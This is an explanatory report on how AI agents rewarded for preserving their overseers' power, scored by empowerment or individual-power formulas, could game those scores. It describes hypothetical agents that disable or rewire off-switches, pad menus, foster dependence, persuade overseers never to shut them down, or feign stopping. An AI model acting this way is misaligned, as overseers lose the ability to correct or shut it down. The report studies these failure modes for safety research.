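# How AI agents rewarded for preserving their overseers' options could game the measure

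## How an overseer's power is turned into a score

Human-empowerment objectives are a family of proposals in AI safety for keeping AI systems correctable. The designer rewards the agent according to how much its overseers can still bring about, rather than giving it a task of its own or a list of human values. An overseer is anyone entitled to direct, correct or shut down the agent. Because rewards in machine learning are numbers, the designer needs a formula that takes a situation and returns a score for the overseer's power.

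The designer wants the score to measure usable power, meaning what the overseer can bring about in practice given their knowledge, abilities and resources. Nobody has a formula for this, so the published scores instead use quantities a computer can calculate, such as the number of distinct results a person's actions could produce, or the chance that a person would reach each of several goals if they tried. An agent could therefore raise the score, or hold it steady, while the overseer loses real control.

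### Why reward an agent for someone else's power

A machine that helps people normally has to infer what they want. *AvE* (2020), a paper on assistive agents by Yuqing Du and colleagues, describes how an assistant that infers the wrong goal gives worse help, and the person does worse too. Du and colleagues instead have the assistant increase the person's ability to affect the environment and leave the choice of goal to the person.

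*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives a more principled reason for not trying to infer people's goals. Human goals change, behaviour does not show conclusively what they are, and any prediction of them remains uncertain. The paper's agent forms no beliefs about which goals a person actually has. It uses a list of goals people might have and a model of how someone would pursue each one.

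The other attraction is that the agent might accept correction. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being shut down or having its goal rewritten, since either would stop it from pursuing that goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes giving large general-purpose models the single overriding objective of empowering a designated person to guide, correct and control them. Such a system would keep itself running only because it is that person's tool, and it would still obey a shutdown command. Heitzig and Potham likewise expect corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, to emerge from their objective without a separate rule.

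So far these are arguments. Potham and Harms propose a research agenda and report no experiments. Heitzig and Potham analyse a few toy situations mathematically and offer most of their claims about behaviour beyond these situations as hypotheses.

Ignoring people's goals also has a drawback. Someone who signs a ten-year lease gives up options on purpose, and an agent rewarded for preserving options has a reason to interfere. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Vivek Myers and colleagues, identifies this as perhaps the main risk of the approach, since maximising empowerment may conflict with a person's goal when pursuing it limits their capacity to pursue others. The choice of whom to empower also matters. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping one user can take power away from a bystander.

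### From bacteria to overseers

The idea comes from *Empowerment*, a 2005 conference paper in which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one quantity that could underlie many different drives in living things. A bacterium seeks sugar, a chimpanzee seeks status and a person seeks money, and success gives each of them more possible courses of action. The paper also cites the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players began to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. Klyubin and colleagues proposed that organisms act as though they were increasing their own influence over what they can perceive, and they took their measure of that influence from information theory.

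They acknowledged that the measure ignores whether an ability is useful. If an agent lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes detect, evolution driven by empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash is useless. This is tolerable in a hypothesis about how sensors evolve, but worrying when the same quantity is used to measure human control over a machine.

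In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) describe a robot that chooses its actions partly to keep a human's empowerment high. In one simulation, a laser blocks the human's path but doesn't harm the robot, and the human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam. They also define human-to-robot transfer empowerment, which measures how much the human's actions can influence what the robot senses. A robot that maximises it has an incentive to stay within the human's reach and respond predictably. Salge and Polani have doubts about relying on a kill switch alone, since a robot may be doing something vital when it stops.

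Starting in 2020, researchers trained assistants on versions of the idea, replacing the exact measure with estimates that a learning system can compute. *AvE* added human empowerment to an ordinary reward, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* used learned representations to scale up the approach. Both leave the person's goals out of the calculation.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) brought goals back into the measure. Heitzig and Potham objected that the older measure has no clear interpretation in terms of what a person can achieve. They replaced it with something close to a count of attainable goals, adjusted for the person's limited knowledge and reasoning. The 2026 paper rebuilds that count from axioms. Potham and Harms differ slightly from this line of work because they care more about the objective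 than about any particular formula, though they cite a formal metric by Harms as a candidate.

### The control panel and the meaning of a bit

Suppose an agent is working and its overseer has four labeled buttons. One makes the agent continue, one changes its task, one sends it for retraining and one shuts it down. Each button always does what it is labeled to do, the overseer knows which is which, and the overseer loses nothing by pressing any of them.

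Information theory measures a choice like this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among four equally likely outcomes carries 2 bits, because it takes two such questions to identify the outcome. A choice among eight carries 3 bits, and a choice among $k$ equally likely outcomes carries $\log_2 k$ bits.

Now imagine a colleague in another room who sees only what the agent does next and tries to work out which button the overseer pressed. Mutual information is the average amount the colleague learns:

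$$\mathrm{MI}(A;S') = \sum_{a,\,s'} p(a)\,p(s'\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{p(s')}$$

Here $a$ is a button, $s'$ is a later state of the world, $p(a)$ is how often the overseer presses that button, $p(s'\mid a)$ is the chance that pressing it leads to $s'$, and $p(s')$ is how often $s'$ occurs overall. If the overseer presses all four buttons equally often, the colleague goes from 2 bits of uncertainty to none, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If somebody has wired every button to "continue", the colleague learns nothing and the mutual information is zero.

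Mutual information depends on the overseer's habits. An overseer who presses "continue" 97 per cent of the time, and each of the other buttons 1 per cent of the time, generates only about 0.24 bits. Yet the panel is as good as before. Channel-capacity empowerment removes the habits by taking the largest value that any pattern of pressing could produce:

$$\mathfrak{E}_h(s) = \max_{p(a)} \mathrm{MI}(A;S')$$

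Here $h$ is the human and $s$ is the present state. For the panel, pressing each button equally often gives the maximum, so the capacity is 2 bits. This pattern is used only to score the situation, and real overseers aren't expected to press buttons at random. Similarly, Salge and Polani remark that an agent maximising its own empowerment may favour a place where it could jump off a cliff, even though it would never choose to jump, because having the option raises its empowerment.

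The formula comes in several versions. Klyubin and colleagues consider a sequence of $n$ actions and the reading on the agent's own sensor $n$ steps later, so influence that the agent cannot perceive is not counted. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses the whole sequence of later states, or trajectory, and lets each action depend on what has happened so far, which gives the most generous measure of a person's influence. When nothing happens by chance, the capacity in this version is $\log_2$ of the number of distinguishable trajectories. Someone also has to choose how far ahead to look. Salge and Polani regard this time horizon as a critical limitation, because a short one misses choices that restrict a person now and benefit them later.

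No goal appears anywhere in these formulas.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

Individual power, the score of Heitzig and Potham, starts with a goal list. A goal on the list is a condition the world might satisfy, which the formula represents as the set of states where the condition holds. "The agent is shut down" is one such set. For each goal the agent computes attainment capability, the discounted probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it:

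$$C(s,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ satisfies } g\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is final and does not satisfy } g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(s',g)\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The calculation runs backwards from the end. A state where the goal holds gets 1, and a dead end gets 0. Any other state gets the average value of the states that might come next, multiplied by a discount $\gamma$, a number just below 1 that makes slower success count for less. Computing the average, written $\mathbb{E}$, requires a prediction of what the person will do. This comes from the human model, which is the agent's assumption about how a person would act for each goal they might hold, and can include mistakes, habits and social norms. The agent's behaviour stays the same across these possible goals, because the agent does not know which one is real.

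The capabilities then go into a single number:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the goal list and $\zeta$ (zeta) is an exponent above 1. For the control panel the list has four goals, one for each thing the agent might do next. The overseer can reach every one for certain. With no discount, a setting that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow, each capability is 1, the sum is 4, and the score is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

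The exponent $\zeta$ sets how much reliability matters. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham compare a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with a person who can choose between two coin tosses, which have four possible outcomes between them, each with a 50 per cent chance if its toss is chosen. With $\zeta = 2$, the value they favour, the certain outcomes contribute $1 + 1 = 2$, or 1 bit, while the coin tosses contribute $4 \times \tfrac14 = 1$, or 0 bits. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases, because the outcome still shows which coin the person chose.

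The 2026 paper derives the shape of the formula from axioms. The score must depend only on how capabilities are distributed, not on what the goals are called. It must rise with every capability, and a goal that nobody can reach must add nothing. Together with an independence axiom, these requirements mean that the formula must be a sum over goals. A preference for reliable attainment makes larger capabilities count more than proportionally, and the requirement that equal delays never change a ranking means that each capability must be raised to an exponent above 1. The logarithm follows from requiring that power add up across two situations that do not interact. The proof shows that the formula follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms capture power. For the attainment step, the axioms do not even determine a single function. They allow a whole family, and Heitzig and Potham say that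 they picked the simplest.

When there are several people, the full reward combines their individual scores so that losses to the least powerful count most. At one setting, taking a person from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain to a second person who started with 1 bit. The reward also combines scores from future moments and allows for uncertainty. The agent then acts by soft maximisation, choosing higher-scoring actions more often but not always the top one.

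The score's appeal for correctability becomes clear when someone damages the panel. The figures below use $\zeta = 2$ and no discount, and assume the overseer always presses the right button for the current goal.

| State of the panel | Channel capacity | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| All four buttons work | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Shutdown works half the time; otherwise the agent continues | 1.70 bits | 1.70 bits |
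| Shutdown is disconnected; the agent continues | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Every button works 90% of the time and otherwise triggers one of the other three at random | 1.37 bits | 1.70 bits |

An agent that disconnects its off-switch loses about 0.42 bits on either score. This loss is a simple example of the argument for corrigibility, which is sound within its limits.

The last row shows that the scores are different quantities. They coincide on the intact panel because every result is certain and is also somebody's possible goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated a thousand random one-step environments with 50 states each, and ranked the states twice, once by channel capacity and once by a quantity that never falls as individual power rises. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Every outcome was a possible goal in those environments too, which makes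 the rankings more likely to agree.

### How a score parts from its target

Return to the panel whose shutdown button works half the time. Repairing the button gains 0.30 bits on either score. Adding a switch that turns a status lamp from green to blue doubles the number of distinguishable results and gains a full bit of channel capacity. An agent paid in channel capacity and allowed one change would fit the lamp. (Individual power gains nothing from the lamp unless its colour is on the goal list.)

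A designer might miss this problem because, on the panels people actually build, more distinguishable results usually do mean more control, so the score would behave well in tests. But an agent seeking the highest score searches panels nobody would otherwise build, and it settles on one where the sum of real power and the formula's error is highest. Unless the error is small everywhere, a wider search tends to find panels where the error is large. Economists call a version of this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

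Heitzig and Potham write that their metrics "will almost certainly miss some subtle but potentially important aspects" of power, and that full maximisation might drive those aspects to undesirable states. They give this as a reason for maximising softly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, do not claim that either score is a safe objective by itself.

An agent games a score when it changes the world so that the formula, computed correctly, gives a high value. Suppose the agent keeps all four buttons working but arranges its work so that shutdown would wipe out a year of the overseer's records. The panel still scores 2 bits, and nothing has malfunctioned. Tampering means interfering with the device that computes or reports the score, for instance by overwriting the memory where the score is stored. Engineers can fight tampering with locked-down hardware and independent logs, but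 these don't prevent gaming, because the logs would be accurate. The distinction is less clear when the agent learns its own world model, because the score is computed from that model. Heitzig and Potham worry about "wishful thinking", in which training yields convenient but inaccurate models of the world and of human behaviour. The rest of this report is about gaming.

An agent can game the score only where it can differ from the power the overseer can use, and the panel has several such places. The number of options depends on how finely someone describes the world. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The visible page is the same but the sensations in the hands are different, so the count depends on what one chooses to observe. The score can also include options the overseer cannot use. Channel capacity assumes the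 best possible pattern of presses, even for an overseer who cannot read the labels, and individual power is only as accurate as its model of the human.

The scores also ignore the harm done in reaching a goal. The goal "the agent is shut down" is met whether shutdown did no harm or ruined the overseer, unless somebody wrote the difference into the goal list. Neither score depends on what the overseer wants. That was the original appeal, but it means an agent could persuade an overseer never to press shutdown and the panel would still score 2 bits.

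A score of 2 bits describes the overseer's power while the agent is running. It doesn't measure what the overseer could do without the agent, or could have done had it never arrived. An agent that takes over the overseer's work while the overseer's old skills and equipment decay can raise the overseer's power with the agent running and lower their power without it. The gap between the two is the overseer's dependence on the agent, and neither formula subtracts it.

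## Multiplying options that do not matter

An agent maximising channel capacity has a reason to keep adding status lamps to the control panel. The lamps would be mere clutter if the four buttons still worked, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the agent can prefer a panel full of working lamps on which none of the buttons work.

### Seven lamps against four buttons

Their proof uses rooms and toggles, but it applies directly to the panel. At each of three moments, the overseer can press one of the four buttons, flip one of seven lamp switches, or wait. The agent can run the panel in lamp mode, where only the switches work, or in button mode, where only the buttons work. In button mode, the first button the overseer presses determines what the agent does for the rest of the time.

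Nothing happens by chance in either mode, so the capacity is $\log_2$ of the number of histories an onlooker could tell apart. In lamp mode, pressing a dead button looks the same as waiting. Each moment therefore has eight possible results: one of the seven lamps changes, or none does. Over three moments that makes $8^3 = 512$ histories:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{lamps}} = \log_2 8^3 = 3\log_2 8 = 9 \text{ bits}$$

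In button mode the overseer can press any of four buttons at any of three moments, which makes 12 histories, or never press one, which makes a thirteenth:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{buttons}} = \log_2(4\times 3+1) = \log_2 13 \approx 3.70 \text{ bits}$$

Even this lower figure is somewhat inflated. Choosing among four buttons accounts for 2 bits, and the remaining 1.70 come from being able to press sooner, later or never.

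An agent maximising channel capacity picks lamp mode by a margin of 5.30 bits, and the overseer can then reach none of the four goals. Individual power ranks the modes correctly if the goal list contains only those four goals. It is 2 bits in button mode and minus infinity, the logarithm of zero, in lamp mode.

With $N$ goals, $m$ lamps and $T$ moments, the comparison is between $T\log_2(m+1)$ and $\log_2(NT+1)$. More lamps raise the first quantity and leave the second alone, so the margin has no upper limit. More time also widens it. The overseer can flip lamps at every moment, so the lamp score grows in proportion to $T$, whereas a button press settles things once and the button score grows only with the logarithm of $T$. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that having at least one more lamp than there are goals is always enough for lamp mode to win:

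$$(m+1)^T \ge (N+2)^T \ge 1+T(N+1) > NT+1$$

The middle step is Bernoulli's inequality, $(1+x)^T \ge 1+Tx$, with $x = N+1$. Over longer periods, fewer lamps are enough. For example, with four buttons and five moments, a single lamp beats the whole panel, because $2^5 = 32$ exceeds $4\times 5+1 = 21$.

The example forces the agent to choose between the buttons and the lamps. An agent that could run both would do so, since it would then have 1,280 histories and 10.32 bits (assuming the lamps still respond after a button press). A capacity maximiser therefore has no reason to disable the buttons if it gives up nothing by keeping them. But suppose the panel has eleven sockets, all filled by the four buttons and seven lamp switches. Replacing the shutdown button with an eighth lamp switch raises the count from 1,280 to 1,458, a gain of 0.19 bits. These counts are not in the paper, but they follow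 from its construction. Screen space, engineering time and an overseer's attention are also limited, so I expect trade-offs like this to be common.

Scoring only the final state, as Klyubin and colleagues did, helps a little. In three moments the overseer can reach any pattern with at most three lamps changed. There are 64 such patterns, which gives a score of 6 bits, compared with 2.32 bits for the five final states in button mode. Extra time stops raising the score once every pattern is within reach, but the agent can still raise it by adding lamps.

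The overseer could agree on a code with somebody and use the lamps to signal which of the four goals they want. But this would take only 2 bits, and in lamp mode the agent would still block the goals.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that such environments exist for any number of goals (Proposition 2). The proof doesn't establish how often an agent would encounter one. They address that with an informal but plausible argument that human goals are few and coarse compared with the world. For example, people care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust lies.

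### Counting menus

Economists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to measure freedom. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that the only way to rank menus by freedom of choice that satisfies three plausible axioms is to count the options on each menu, a principle they themselves called naive.

The axioms are simple enough to apply to the panel. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, since none offers a choice. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone. Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which ranks higher.

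A panel whose only option is "shut down" ranks equally with one whose only option is "turn the lamp blue", because neither gives the overseer a choice. If "continue" is added to both, they must still rank equally. So choosing between continuing and shutting down counts as exactly as much freedom as choosing between continuing and changing the colour of a lamp. Repeating the step makes any two panels with the same number of options rank equally, and a panel with more options always ranks higher.

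Each axiom sounds harmless, and Heitzig and Potham use close relatives of two of them. One says that the names of the goals make no difference. The other says that a goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect which situation ranks higher. When the overseer can reach every goal on the list for certain, individual power gives the same ranking of menus as Pattanaik and Xu's.

In a 1979 essay, "What's Wrong with Negative Liberty", the philosopher Charles Taylor had already argued against measuring freedom by counting. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had few traffic lights. Traffic lights stop a Londoner many times a day. A ban on public worship blocks fewer acts, because many people never worship and the rest worship less often than they cross a junction. Anyone who only counts blocked acts could conclude that Albania was the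 freer country. Taylor thought this absurd, because worship matters more to people than an uninterrupted drive. He concluded that nobody can compare freedoms without judging which are significant.

Amartya Sen, the economist whose work on capabilities inspired individual power, made a related objection in his 1990 reply to Pattanaik and Xu. He held that the freedom a set of options gives a person depends on how that person values them. Counting the options does not capture this, because a person choosing among three things they find dreadful has as many options as a person choosing among three things they would love.

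### What weights cost

If every option counts equally, the agent can raise its score by adding trivial ones. The designer could weight the options instead, but then somebody has to decide that being able to shut the agent down matters more than being able to change the colour of a lamp. The score was attractive partly because it seemed to need no such decisions.

Heitzig and Potham's goal list is already a crude set of weights, since it gives each listed goal a weight of one and everything else zero. If the list includes lamp colours, the padding returns in full. When the goals are conjunctions, such as "the agent is shut down and the lamp is green", a free choice of lamp colour adds a whole bit to the score, while disconnecting shutdown removes only 0.42 bits. With three lamps on the list, an agent that disables all four buttons and leaves the lamps working scores 3 bits, while one that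 disables the lamps and leaves the buttons working scores 2.

Heitzig and Potham note in an appendix that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that this can distort the score. They sketch an alternative that drops the separate list of goals and treats every possible state of the world as a goal. This removes the choice of list as a way to manipulate the score, but it also makes every lamp pattern a goal.

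The weights could perhaps come from observation instead of from anybody's values, but they would then undervalue the off-switch. Heitzig and Potham mention a version in which the agent learns which goals people are likely to have and replaces the plain sum over goals with an expected value. The lamps would then add little to the score, because overseers seldom want a particular lamp colour. However, they seldom want a shutdown either. Suppose the agent puts the chance that they do at 1 per cent. Removing the off-switch then lowers the expected value from 1 to 0.99, a loss of about 0.01 bits, against 0.42 when all four goals count equally. (The arithmetic is not from the paper.) An off-switch is valuable because of what is at stake on the rare day when someone needs it, and how often people use it is a poor measure of that.

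Economists have also tried giving more credit when the options differ more. Red and blue versions of the same car would then earn less credit than a car and a train. But someone has to choose how to measure difference. If the measure is emitted light, switching on a floodlight counts as a bigger change than switching off a computer.

I think the dilemma is milder for AI oversight than for the theory of freedom. Nobody can weigh every option a whole population might care about, but the designer of a correctable agent only needs to protect a handful of controls. Hardly anyone would dispute that being able to stop and retrain the agent matters more than its lamps. Writing this into the score is a small value judgement, but it means giving up the idea that the score measures power without anyone deciding what the power is for.

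### Counting ways to change the agent

A designer might try to keep lamps out by scoring only the overseer's influence over the agent itself. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner defined a measure of this kind in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021). A policy here is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. The measure asks how much information the human's policy now could carry into the AI's policy at a later time $n$:

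$$\max_{p(\pi^{H})} \mathrm{MI}\big(\pi^{H}_t;\,\pi^{AI}_n\big)$$

The maximum runs over all mixtures of the human policies $\pi^H$ that a person could think of and carry out. As with channel capacity, it serves only to score the situation.

Measuring the human's influence over the AI's policy instead of its actions excludes some trivial kinds of influence. If an AI follows a fixed rule of jumping left whenever the human does, the human affects its actions but cannot change the rule, so the AI scores zero. If the human can install any of four different policies, the AI scores 2 bits.

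The measure still counts trivial differences between policies, because a policy covers situations that will never arise as well as those that will. If a terminal lets the overseer set what the agent would do in ten situations that never occur, with two possible actions in each, the overseer can install $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ policies. This scores 10 bits, even though the agent will behave the same way under all of them. A terminal offering four useful policies scores only 2 bits.

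Turner noticed the issue. His post correctly observes that an AI which people can modify in many trivial ways would score even higher if they could also modify it in ways that affect its decisions. In the example, the two terminals together would be worth 12 bits. But this doesn't help when the agent must choose between the terminals, just as it didn't help with the sockets.

He also considers an AI that steers people towards changing only what it would do in situations that never arise. He argues that this problem goes away if people can install any policy, because steering them towards a few would then lower the measure. I agree, but that condition is very demanding. An overseer with four buttons, or an hour at a terminal, can specify only a tiny fraction of the possible policies, and the agent may be able to influence which ones.

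tailcalled, commenting on *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, gave a reason to expect this kind of padding. An important change to the agent might stop it from looking for further ways to let people change it. An agent maximising the measure would therefore do well to allow irrelevant changes first. Turner answered that he was describing one aspect of corrigibility and was not proposing a solution, and he added a note to the post saying so. The post itself calls the quantity "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against".

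Another commenter imagined a world with $10^{30}$ good policies and $10^{50}$ bad ones, reasoning that there are more ways for a policy to go wrong than right. Free choice among the good policies scores about 100 bits, while free choice among the bad ones, with no good policy available, scores about 166. The commenter proposed weighting changes by how much people care about them, as Taylor and Sen eventually did.

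The designer could fix part of the problem more easily by treating two policies as the same if they lead to the same behaviour in every situation that can arise. This would reduce the terminal with 1,024 settings to zero bits. Policies that differ only in which lamp they light would still count as different, because their behaviour differs.

### Does human error limit the menu?

Heitzig and Potham address padding differently. People make more mistakes when they face more options, and individual power takes those mistakes into account, so an agent rewarded for it should stop adding options before the overseer is overwhelmed. In Proposition 7, they calculate where an agent would stop. Channel capacity gives an agent no such reason to stop.

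Suppose the agent offers $k$ options, each leading to a different final outcome, and each outcome is one goal on the list. The human is Boltzmann-rational, a standard model of imperfect choice. The option that fulfils the human's goal gets weight $e^{\beta_h}$ and every other option gets weight 1. The number $\beta_h$ is the human's accuracy, and has nothing to do with how strongly the agent maximises. At $\beta_h = 0$ the human picks at random. The chance of getting the intended option is

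$$p(k) = \frac{e^{\beta_h}}{e^{\beta_h}+k-1}$$

There are $k$ goals, each with this attainment capability, so individual power is

$$I_h(k) = \log_2\!\big(k\,p(k)^{\zeta}\big) = \log_2 k+\zeta\log_2 e^{\beta_h}-\zeta\log_2\!\big(e^{\beta_h}+k-1\big)$$

Adding options raises the first term and makes the last one more negative. They balance where the derivative with respect to $k$ is zero, which is where $1/k = \zeta/(e^{\beta_h}+k-1)$. Rearranging gives the best menu size:

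$$k^* = \frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

Padding therefore stops at a finite number of options. To check whether it stops early enough, the table applies the formula at $\beta_h = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$. The figures are calculated from Heitzig and Potham's equations and do not appear in their paper.

| Options on the menu | Chance of getting the intended one | Individual power | Change in power if the agent removes "shut down" |
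|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 bits | −0.29 bits |
| 19 (the best size) | 53% | 2.40 bits | −0.001 bits |
| 91 | 18% | 1.60 bits | +0.01 bits |

An agent that starts from the four-button panel gains 0.80 bits by adding fifteen more options, and the overseer then misses the intended option almost half the time. Heitzig and Potham say their agent avoids overwhelming people, but I doubt anyone would say that of this menu. The measure also gives 4 options the same score as 91.

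A more accurate overseer does not fix this. At the best size, $e^{\beta_h}+k^*-1$ equals $\zeta k^*$, so the chance of success is

$$p(k^*) = \frac{\zeta-1}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta_h}}{e^{\beta_h}-1}\approx 1-\frac1\zeta$$

unless the human is very inaccurate. With $\zeta = 2$ this is about one half. An overseer with $\beta_h = 5$ would press the right button on the four-button panel 98 per cent of the time, but the best menu for that overseer has about 147 options and brings the success rate back down to 50 per cent. Any skill the overseer gains goes into a longer menu.

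A designer could raise $\zeta$, which makes unreliable goals count for less. At $\beta_h = 3$, $\zeta$ would have to be about 5.8 for four options to be the best menu. Heitzig and Potham prefer 2, mainly because of a symmetry. With $k$ goals, a person who can bring about any of them for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits, and at $\zeta = 2$ a person who gets a random one whatever they do has exactly $-\log_2 k$ bits. This symmetry has no bearing on how often an overseer should be able to hit the right button. A very high $\zeta$ is also unsafe. At $\zeta = 10$ the best menu has two options, so the agent would have an incentive to remove two of the four buttons.

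The brake also depends on how people make mistakes. Elsewhere in the same paper, Heitzig and Potham model a human who errs with a fixed probability $\epsilon$. The chance of success then stays close to $1-\epsilon$ however long the menu is, so individual power is roughly $\log_2 k+\zeta\log_2(1-\epsilon)$, which rises without limit as the menu grows. Real people probably fall somewhere between the two models, depending partly on how well the menu is organised.

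Proposition 7 also takes single final states as goals. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham warned against doing this in complex environments, because such a goal list works badly when someone refines the world model. Splitting "continue" into "continue with a green lamp" and "continue with a blue lamp" creates a new goal, which the formula counts just as it would a new power.

Suppose that one of the options is "shut down". An overseer who wants a shutdown fails to get it 13 per cent of the time on the four-button panel and 47 per cent of the time with 19 options. Accidental shutdowns also become rarer, falling from 4.3 to 2.6 per cent of the occasions when the overseer wanted something else. So lengthening the menu makes the agent shut down less often whether or not the overseer wants it to. If a wrong press does no harm, the overseer can try again, and with 19 options would get a shutdown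 within four presses about 95 per cent of the time. Proposition 7 assumes that every press is final, which may be nearly true in an emergency.

The last column of the table worries me more. The argument that an agent rewarded for individual power would leave its off-switch alone depends on the agent losing reward if it removes the switch. On the four-button panel with an error-prone overseer, this loss is 0.29 bits. At the best menu size it is about a thousandth of a bit, because adding or removing one option at a maximum barely changes the score. An agent that maximises softly would then be nearly as likely to remove the button as to keep it. On a menu that is already too long, removing "shut down" raises the score, because the overseer has one fewer wrong button to press.

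Designers of factory machinery keep the emergency stop away from the other controls so that adding controls does not make it harder to find. An AI designer could likewise fix the shutdown button outside the menu and forbid the agent to move it. That would work against this kind of padding, but the protection would come from the designer's rule, not the score.

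## Counting options the overseer cannot use

Suppose someone crosses the wires behind the control panel. "Shut down" now makes the agent continue, "continue" sends it for retraining, "retrain" changes its task, and "change task" shuts it down. Each button still does something different, so channel capacity is still 2 bits, but an overseer who believes the labels gets the wrong result every time.

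There are 24 ways to connect four buttons to four results, one button to each result, and all of them score 2 bits. Only one makes every button match its label. The "shut down" button shuts the agent down in six of them, and no button matches its label in nine.

### Why mutual information misses crossed wires

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this (Proposition 3). They state it for a quantity they call goal revelation, which is the mutual information between the goal $G$ that the overseer is pursuing and the trajectory $\xi$ that follows. It measures how well an onlooker could work out the goal from what happens:

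$$\mathrm{MI}(G;\xi)=H(\xi)-H(\xi\mid G)$$

Here $H(\xi)$ is an onlooker's uncertainty about what will happen, and $H(\xi\mid G)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once they know the goal. Suppose the overseer acts as before for each goal, but the interface now produces what pursuing a different goal used to produce. The same things happen equally often, but under different goals. Because all goals are equally likely, both terms and their difference stay the same. Yet every attainment capability drops to zero, provided that pursuing one goal on the original interface never achieved another by accident.

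The example has two goals. Pursuing either one succeeds 90 per cent of the time and otherwise ends in the same failure. An onlooker therefore learns 1 bit about which goal was pursued in nine cases out of ten and nothing in the tenth, so goal revelation averages 0.9 bits. If somebody swaps the two successful results, so that pursuing one goal achieves the other, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the success rate falls from 90 per cent to zero. Individual power with $\zeta = 2$ also falls, from 0.70 bits to minus infinity.

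The proof shows that no statistic that ignores which goal goes with which result can guarantee that the overseer can attain anything. Channel capacity also ignores this pairing. It is calculated using the pattern of presses that conveys the most information, and crossing the wires changes which pattern that is without changing the capacity.

An agent maximising channel capacity gained by replacing buttons with lamps, but it gains nothing by crossing the wires, so it is indifferent between correct and crossed wiring. A small difference in reliability is enough to break the tie. For example, a correctly wired panel whose shutdown button fails half the time scores 1.70 bits, so the agent prefers a panel with every wire crossed and no faults, which scores 2 bits.

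Disobedience can even beat partial obedience. Imagine an agent that never does what the overseer asks and instead picks one of the other three results at random. An onlooker who sees the result can rule out one button, which is worth $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.42$ bits. If each button instead works half the time and otherwise triggers one of the other three results at random, the capacity is only 0.21 bits. The agent that never obeys scores twice as much as the one that obeys half the time. (These panel figures are worked out from the formulas and are not in the paper.)

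### Can the overseer learn the new wiring?

One objection is that people adapt. If the wiring stays fixed and the overseer can see what each press does, three presses are enough to work out all four buttons. The overseer would then act differently for each goal, so Proposition 3's condition that behaviour stays the same would no longer hold, and all four capabilities would return to 1.

This works best for controls that people use often, and they seldom use an off-switch. An overseer may first press it in an emergency, or may avoid testing it because a test would interrupt valuable work. It may also be hard to tell whether the switch worked if the agent reports that it has stopped but keeps running elsewhere.

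The overseer cannot learn the wiring at all if the agent changes it before each press without showing them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, however, assume that the human sees the whole state of the world. If that state includes the current wiring, the capacity calculation uses the best pattern of pressing for that wiring, so the panel still scores 2 bits every time, even though the real overseer is guessing.

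Some evidence on how well people adapt comes from research on assistive interfaces, which turn signals such as eye movements into commands for a computer or robot. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) wanted to train such interfaces without knowing what the user was trying to do. They noted that randomly shuffling the keys on a keyboard leaves the information passing from keypress to screen unchanged, because each key still produces its own character, but makes the keyboard much harder to use.

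Their repair adds a term for how well the situation predicts the user's command:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{MI}(x_t;s_{t+1}\mid s_t)}_{\text{influence on what happens}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{MI}(s_t;x_t)}_{\text{predictability of commands}}=\mathrm{MI}\big(x_t;(s_t,s_{t+1})\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the command, $s_t$ the state before it and $s_{t+1}$ the state after. The added term rests on an assumption about people, namely that they give noisier commands through a confusing interface, because they guess under time pressure or try one key after another. Rewarding low noise alone would be a mistake, since an interface could then score well by frustrating users until they always gave the same command. The added term avoids this by also rewarding variety in the commands overall.

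Reddy and colleagues tested the repaired score on about 540,000 time steps of recorded use in five settings, including typing by eye gaze and landing a simulated spacecraft. It predicted how well users did in four of the five, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. The researchers then had 12 people steer a cursor with a mouse whose movements the interface rotated. When the rotation was random, people set off in the wrong direction, oscillated around the target, or got stuck at the edge of the screen because they forgot how to steer away from it. When the interface adjusted its own rotation to raise the repaired score, people reached the targets much more directly, in under half an hour of training.

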